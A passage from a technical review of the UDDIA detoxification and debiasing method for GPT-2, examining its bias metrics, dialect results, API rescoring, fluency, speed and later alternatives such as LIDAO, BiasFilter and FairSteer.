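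The toxicity gap is also a poor measure of bias. It appears to be the share of pairs in which exactly one of the two prompts drew a toxic continuation. Every reported value corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 175, and in the dialect test below, the same measure is 23.3 for GPT-2 although the group averages differ by only 10.4 points. If so, the measure ignores which group fares worse. If only the prompt about women drew a toxic continuation in 18 pairs, and only the prompt about men did in another 18, the model would show no overall bias, but the gap would still be 20.6.

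The measure also depends on the model's overall toxicity. At a toxicity probability of 10%, the gap cannot exceed 20, however biased the model is. UDDIA-u's improvement over GPT-2, from 36 mixed pairs to 27, could therefore come partly or wholly from its lower toxicity.

These results give only limited support to the paper's premise that detoxification makes social bias worse. DAPT and PPLM widened the combined gap, but DExperts, which removed far more toxicity than either, slightly narrowed it. PPLM's result looks especially unreliable because the method left toxicity almost unchanged but produced 12 more mixed pairs than GPT-2. All three earlier methods did widen the perplexity gap, in line with the findings of Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues. UDDIA-b, the version meant to reduce bias, had the largest combined gap in the table.

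### Dialect

Yang and colleagues also tested UDDIA on 2,019 pairs of prompts, each with one version in African-American English and one in standard American English. Here they give the toxicity probability for each group, so it is possible to see which one fares worse:

| Measure | GPT2-Large | DAPT | DExperts | UDDIA-t | UDDIA-u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, standard English (%) | 73.5 | 40.8 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 10.2 |
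| Toxicity probability, African-American English (%) | 83.9 | 48.9 | 29.8 | 33.1 | 23.9 |
| Difference in points (computed by subtraction) | 10.4 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| Toxicity gap within pairs | 23.3 | 32.2 | 28.2 | 31.8 | 23.0 |
| Regard gap | 3.30 | 4.45 | 5.26 | 4.63 | 4.61 |

UDDIA-u, the version with the debiasing loss, produced the least toxicity for both dialects but the largest difference between them. Prompts in African-American English were 2.3 times as likely as those in the other dialect to draw a toxic continuation from UDDIA-u, compared with 1.1 times for GPT-2. Part of this increase is a ceiling effect, because GPT-2's rates were so high that they left little room for a difference. Odds (the probability of a toxic continuation divided by the probability of none) are less sensitive to this ceiling. The ratio of the two dialects' odds was still highest for UDDIA-u,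 at 2.8, compared with about 1.9 for GPT-2, DExperts and UDDIA-t.

The toxicity gap within pairs does not reflect this change. It barely moved, from 23.3 to 23.0, because only the African-American English prompt drew toxicity in slightly more pairs, and only the other prompt did in slightly fewer. Yang and colleagues write in their limitations that the gap between groups has narrowed but still exists. For dialect, however, the difference between the group averages widened.

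The race classifier may be the reason, because its seed words carry little information about dialect. Perspective API may also exaggerate the difference. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the API disproportionately flags African-American English, and that outsiders cannot establish why because Google did not document who labelled the training data. But the regard gap, which a different classifier measures, also grew, from 3.30 to 4.61.

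### Rescoring and reproducibility

Google retrains Perspective API without numbering the versions, so the same text can receive different scores at different times. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection in February 2023, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

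They also rescored texts from UDDIA-t with a threshold of 40. The average maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the texts were the same and only months old. Yang and colleagues had taken the other methods' scores from Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper, so their comparison mixed scores from different versions of the API. *Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023), which presents a later detoxification method, gives updated figures for all of them:

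| Method | Average maximum toxicity, published (%) | Average maximum toxicity, updated (%) | Toxicity probability, published (%) | Toxicity probability, updated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 52.7 | 39 | 52.0 | 25 |
| PPLM | 52.0 | 38 | 51.8 | 24 |
| DAPT | 42.8 | 27 | 36.0 | 9 |
| GeDi | 36.3 | 24 | 21.7 | 6 |
| UDDIA-t | 33.2 | 24 | 17.2 | 4 |
| DExperts (new texts) | 31.4 | 21 | 12.8 | 2 |

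UDDIA-t no longer had a lower average maximum toxicity than GeDi. To compare the shifts, Pozzobon and colleagues placed the methods on a scale from 0 for the least toxic to 1 for the most toxic. On average maximum toxicity, UDDIA-t rose by 0.11 and DAPT fell by 0.15, while GeDi and PPLM hardly moved. On toxicity probability, however, UDDIA-t fell by 0.03. UDDIA-t still removed most of GPT-2's toxicity, and DExperts still removed slightly more.

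The rescoring did not include UDDIA-u, so comparing its 6.5% with the 12.8% for DExperts still mixes scores from different dates. The test on gendered prompts is a fairer comparison because every method had to generate new texts, which the researchers probably scored at about the same time. In that test, UDDIA-u's toxicity probability was again about half that of DExperts (10.0% against 19.7%).

Nobody will be able to repeat these measurements after December 31, 2026, when Perspective API will shut down, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, but the archive cannot be used to score new text from a model.

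Yang and colleagues list their settings in detail but don't link to their code or generated texts. Pozzobon and colleagues seem to have received UDDIA's texts privately, since they thank Yang's team for collaborating but credit the other teams for publishing their texts. Anyone rebuilding UDDIA can start from the public DExperts code, on which its implementation is based, but would have to resolve the paper's contradictions, including one about whether UDDIA-u applies its debiasing loss at every token.

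## Fluency, speed and the choice between methods

Yang and colleagues describe UDDIA-t as the first method to make a model's text less toxic and more fluent at the same time. They measured fluency by perplexity under GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model. With a redo threshold (TH) of 30, UDDIA-t's texts had an average perplexity of 22.64, compared with 25.45 for plain GPT2-Large. With a threshold of 40, the average was 26.92, slightly worse than GPT2-Large. The earlier methods all raised perplexity further: DAPT to 31.21, DExperts to 32.41, PPLM to 32.58 and GeDi to 60.03.

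### Where the low perplexity comes from

The toxicity classifier's gradient steps alone seem to make the text much less predictable, and redo brings the perplexity back down. In Yang and colleagues' test, perplexity was 47.08 without redo and 22.40 with it, while toxicity probability hardly changed. This result seems to conflict with their suggestion that the gradient leads the model towards more natural sentences as well as less toxic ones.

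Redo selects texts by their perplexity under the original GPT2-Large, and the evaluation then scores the remaining texts with GPT2-XL. The two models differ in size but share a design and training data, so they tend to assign low perplexity to the same texts. Selecting texts by nearly the same measure used to score them would improve any method's score.

Suppose half of a model's texts have a perplexity of 20 and half have 50, for an average of 35. A program draws up to six texts per prompt and keeps the first one below 30. Only one prompt in 64 then ends up with a text at 50, and the average falls to 20.5, although the model is the same. A fair comparison would give GPT-2 and DExperts six attempts and the same threshold, but the paper does not include one.

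Redo also tunes fewer layers at each new attempt, so selection may not explain the whole gain. Yang and colleagues ran UDDIA-t without redo, tuning a fixed 3, 6, 12 or 18 layers. Tuning few layers kept the text fluent but removed less toxicity, and redo balanced the two better than any fixed number did. However, only the version with redo could discard texts. Redrawing rejected texts while still tuning all 18 layers would separate the effect of selection from that of tuning fewer layers.

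One result suggests that perplexity can fall without selection. On the 175 pairs of gendered prompts, UDDIA-b, which normally works without redo, had a perplexity of 22.68, compared with 24.57 for GPT2-Large. But UDDIA-b raised perplexity from 11.35 to 12.66 in its main tests, which used the 12-layer GPT-2.

### Whether the texts read better

A text with low perplexity can still be nonsense. Adversarial triggers lowered GPT-2's perplexity on the simple gender prompts from 10.77 to 9.09, but one of the samples continues "The man was described as" with "having a mean plasma level of 0.5%".

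On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters gave GPT-2 an average fluency score of 3.86, UDDIA-t 3.77 and DExperts 3.71. Yang and colleagues mark UDDIA-t's toxicity rating as statistically significant, but not its fluency rating. In an appendix they describe GPT-2 and UDDIA-t as about equally fluent, which is a fairer summary than the claim that UDDIA-t is more fluent.

In the debiasing test, the ratings were 4.03 for GPT-2, 3.82 for UDDIA-b and 2.03 for A-INLP, an earlier method. A-INLP's text often repeated phrases ("highly intelligent highly intelligent"). UDDIA-b's clear advantage over A-INLP does not depend on redo.

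The correlation between perplexity and the human ratings was 0.41, so perplexity accounts for about 17% (0.41²) of the variation in the ratings. Perplexity can help identify badly broken text, but a difference as small as that between 22.64 and 25.45 is weak evidence of what a reader would notice.

MAUVE compares a collection of model texts with a collection of human texts, and a higher score means the two are more alike. On the simple gender prompts, UDDIA-b scored 0.438, GPT-2 0.416 and A-INLP 0.334. This supports the view that UDDIA-b does little damage to the text, but Yang and colleagues do not report MAUVE for UDDIA-t.

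### Predicting text that people wrote

UDDIA's worst result is its perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In this test, the steered model predicts existing text instead of writing its own, so redo has nothing to select.

| Model | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 22.79 |
| GPT2-Large with a trigger | 26.23 |
| UDDIA-t | 1,580 |
| DExperts | 45,707 |

On geometric average, UDDIA-t gives the correct next token a probability 69 times lower than GPT2-Large does. For DExperts, the factor is about 2,000. UDDIA-b also raises the perplexity of the 12-layer GPT-2, from 39.80 to 1,963.

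Yang and colleagues explain that these methods take their signals only from classifiers or helper models, some of which were trained on online comments, a very different kind of text. They say UDDIA does better than DExperts because it tunes few parameters. UDDIA also lacks PPLM's penalty for straying from the original model, which may also have made UDDIA's result worse. In Xu and colleagues' tests, PPLM only about doubled perplexity on White-Aligned English, although the model was smaller and the text was different.

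A model with a perplexity of 1,580 can still write readable sentences, because the program generates text only from the most likely tokens and sensible words can remain among them. Perplexity is a much harsher test, since a few correct tokens with probabilities near zero can raise it enormously. Giving correct tokens such low probabilities could matter in translation or question answering, where the model has to produce one particular word. Yang and colleagues did not test UDDIA on these tasks and list this as a limitation.

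### Time and memory

UDDIA-t uses little memory but is slow. These are the figures for GPT2-Large, writing one text at a time:

| Method | Seconds per token | GPU memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 0.03 | 4.46 |
| DAPT | 0.03 | 4.46 |
| GeDi | 0.03 | 5.32 |
| DExperts | 0.10 | 11.53 |
| UDDIA-t, TH = 40 | 0.59 | 5.36 |
| UDDIA-t, TH = 30 | 0.70 | 5.36 |
| PPLM | 1.40 | 5.59 |

UDDIA-t takes 0.70 seconds per token, so a 20-token continuation takes 14 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for plain GPT2-Large. The full toxicity test requires up to five million tokens, which would take one graphics card about 40 days with UDDIA-t and less than two with plain GPT2-Large. DExperts is much faster than UDDIA-t but has to keep three language models in memory.

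Most of UDDIA-t's extra time comes from the gradient steps. Yang and colleagues found that redo at most doubled the time per token, partly because later attempts tune fewer layers and so run faster. Without redo, UDDIA-t would therefore need at least 0.35 seconds per token, more than ten times as long as GPT2-Large.

UDDIA-b, with its simpler classifier, runs much faster. On the 12-layer GPT-2, it took 1.56 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 1.34 for the unmodified model and 2.68 for the model with a trigger, which lengthens the input. Finding the triggers took several more hours.

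### Choosing the redo threshold

A lower threshold (TH) makes redo stricter, which gives lower perplexity but more repeated attempts. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards.) Yang and colleagues recommend measuring the unmodified model's average perplexity on similar prompts, with continuations of the same length, and setting TH at or slightly above that average. Many texts pass at the first attempt with a perplexity well below TH, so the final average is usually lower than TH.

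For GPT2-Large, whose average was 25.45, settings of 30 and 40 gave similar toxicity, but the stricter one took about a fifth longer.

A single perplexity threshold works less well when prompts vary in dialect. GPT2-Large's continuations had an average perplexity of 26.63 for prompts in standard American English and 60.22 for prompts in African-American English. A threshold near 30 would suit the first group but would reject much of what the model normally writes for the second. UDDIA-t was slower on the African-American English prompts, at 1.12 seconds per token compared with 0.74, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign of more repeated attempts.

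UDDIA-t lowered perplexity on these prompts from 60.22 to 28.22, and Yang and colleagues present the narrower gap between dialects as an improvement in fluency. But GPT-2 predicts African-American English poorly, so redo may simply reject continuations in that dialect until the model produces one closer to standard English. Each new attempt also weakens the detoxification, which may help explain why UDDIA-t's texts were more often toxic for these prompts. Checking the dialect of the accepted texts would test the first explanation, and comparing toxicity by number of attempts would test the second. Until someone runs these tests, setting a separate threshold for each dialect would be safer.

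### Larger models

Yang and colleagues also tried UDDIA-b on larger versions of GPT-2. Without it, the larger models were more fluent but also more biased overall. UDDIA-b still reduced the bias, but by less in larger models. The researchers left open whether the method would work on a model as large as GPT-3.

The best evidence on larger models comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024). *LIDAO* tests UDDIA on GPT2-Large and on two models with about seven billion parameters, OPT and Falcon-7B-Instruct, using the 175 pairs of gendered prompts from the UDDIA paper. The researchers left out redo because they found that it often added running time for little improvement once the learning rate was right. Their learning rate for GPT2-Large was 0.01, a sixth of the original. They also discarded all texts with a perplexity above 200, which makes every method look more fluent.

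Liu, Wang and colleagues, who propose their own method, LIDAO, argue that UDDIA does more than it needs to. UDDIA tries to make each token uninformative about both gender and a property such as sentiment. They argue that each token need only be uninformative about one of the two, given the text so far. The model may write "she", for example, as long as this does not make a negative sentence more likely.

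One step in the published proof does not follow from this condition alone, but the result is correct. If each token changes the expected gender or the expected sentiment but never both, the changes cannot be correlated, and the two end up independent. However, the guarantee holds only for exact quantities, and LIDAO uses the same approximate losses as UDDIA. At each token, it minimises either the smaller of the two rescaled losses or the product of the original losses.

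An extension, eLIDAO, deals with continuations that never mention the gender named in the prompt. It runs the model a second time with an instruction to mention that gender often, and takes the probabilities of gendered words from this second run.

| Measure and model | Unmodified | PPLM | UDDIA | LIDAO | eLIDAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity in the sentiment test, GPT2-Large | 23.20 | 37.06 | 33.85 | 28.43 | 29.25 |
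| Perplexity in the sentiment test, OPT | 25.52 | 52.10 | 63.83 | 43.31 | 41.38 |
| Perplexity in the sentiment test, Falcon | 29.44 | 72.77 | 31.79 | 31.67 | 31.90 |
| Toxicity gap between genders, GPT2-Large | 16.84 | 1.22 | 11.74 | 8.28 | 5.91 |
| Toxicity gap between genders, OPT | 0.78 | 1.78 | 2.94 | 6.29 | 4.80 |
| Toxicity gap between genders, Falcon | 0.79 | 19.38 | 3.97 | 1.30 | 1.03 |

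Without redo, UDDIA raised GPT2-Large's perplexity by almost half, which again suggests that redo produced the original fluency result. It more than doubled OPT's perplexity but did little harm to Falcon's, so model size alone does not determine the effect. The toxicity gap is the difference between the genders in maximum toxicity score, multiplied by 100. It was already tiny for the two larger models, and every method widened it. With only five continuations per prompt, some of these changes may be noise.

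LIDAO's advantage over UDDIA in perplexity barely showed in human judgments. Two annotators compared 70 pairs of texts for each model and method, judging fluency and friendliness together. On GPT2-Large, they preferred LIDAO in 22.9% of pairs and UDDIA in 20.0%, and called the rest ties. Neither LIDAO version led by more than the equivalent of two pairs out of 70 in any of the six comparisons.

### Methods that avoid gradients during generation

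*BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses selection to reduce bias, whereas UDDIA uses it only for fluency. The model writes several versions of the next 128 tokens, and a reward model scores them for fairness. The program keeps the best four, extends them and repeats, with up to eight candidates at a time. For an answer of 512 tokens, the model may therefore write about eight times as much text as the user sees. The method needs no access to the model's weights, and Cheng and colleagues also applied it to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o.

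BiasFilter's reward model does need training. Cheng and colleagues collected 30,000 texts, had GPT-4 rate their bias and, with human checks, built about 4,200 pairs that each match a more biased text with a less biased one. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BiasFilter lowered the bias score for continuations about gender from 15.8 to 9.3, while DExperts raised it to 16.8. In conversations about age, BiasFilter lowered the score only from 19.4 to 19.1.

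The evaluation has a weakness similar to redo's, because GPT-4 both rated the training texts and graded the results. Regard scores, which come from a separate classifier, show a more modest effect. For the same model's continuations, they rose from 0.39 to 0.41 for gender and fell from 0.47 to 0.45 for race.

*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a steering vector computed in advance. The vector is the average difference in the model's activations at one middle layer across 110 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one has a biased answer and the other an unbiased answer. While the model runs, a linear classifier checks the activation at that layer, and the program adds the vector only if the classifier detects bias. This method requires access to the activations but takes almost no extra computation.

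FairSteer raised accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions designed to expose stereotypes, across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Llama-2-13B's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 74.0%. These scores are probably too high. The classifier's data included 58,492 BBQ questions, the size of the whole benchmark, so the test probably reused questions from training. UNQOVER, a separate set of questions, provides better evidence. The same model improved from 34.0% to 53.0% on it. Results in open-ended writing varied widely. The bias score assigned by GPT-4 fell from 20.3 to 14.2 for Vicuna-13B but only from 19.4 to 19.2 for Llama-3-8B.

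FairSteer harmed ordinary prediction far less than UDDIA did. On WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia text, the biggest increase in perplexity was from 34.73 to 36.63, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. This may be partly because FairSteer's classifier rarely detects bias in such text, so the vector is seldom added, whereas UDDIA-t intervenes at every token.

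| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Extra work during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDDIA | Weights and gradients | Seed words and a small toxicity classifier | Gradient steps, plus redo when detoxifying |
| LIDAO | Weights and gradients | Seed words and a small classifier for each property | One gradient step per token; eLIDAO adds a second run of the model |
| BiasFilter | Text output only | Reward model trained on about 4,200 pairs | Up to eight candidates and their scoring |
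| FairSteer | Activations | Classifier trained on labelled questions; 110 prompt pairs | A linear check and sometimes a vector addition |

Of these three later methods, only LIDAO was evaluated with UDDIA as a baseline. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) tests eight common debiasing methods on the same questions and conversations, but it covers only prompting and further training, so it leaves out UDDIA. Its measure of bias is more realistic than that of many earlier evaluations, because it scores the answers users would read instead of comparing the probabilities a model gives to biased and unbiased text. UDDIA-b's clearest success, on local bias, was measured in the older way.

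### Which method suits which need

Someone who can access a model only through a company's interface cannot use UDDIA, LIDAO or FairSteer. Prompting is their cheapest option, and BiasFilter is worth trying if the interface can continue a partly written answer and they can afford the extra text. For a model with open weights that gives stereotyped answers to questions, FairSteer has better evidence than UDDIA and takes much less compute to run. However, FairSteer is not a detoxification method, and toxicity rose slightly in two of the six models tested.

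For detoxifying a GPT-2 model, DExperts is usually a better choice than UDDIA-t. It removed slightly more toxicity and ran about seven times as fast, but it needs enough memory for three models. DAPT removed less toxicity but added no time per token, which matters for a system that writes a lot of text. UDDIA-u may suit cases where memory is short and low toxicity matters more than speed. For social bias alone, UDDIA-b is an option for gender bias that takes little compute. Triggers reduced racial bias more but sometimes pushed the text off topic.

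UDDIA's remaining advantage is flexibility. A researcher with a small open model can define a new objective, take its gradient and immediately see the effect on the text, without first training a helper model or collecting pairs of prompts.
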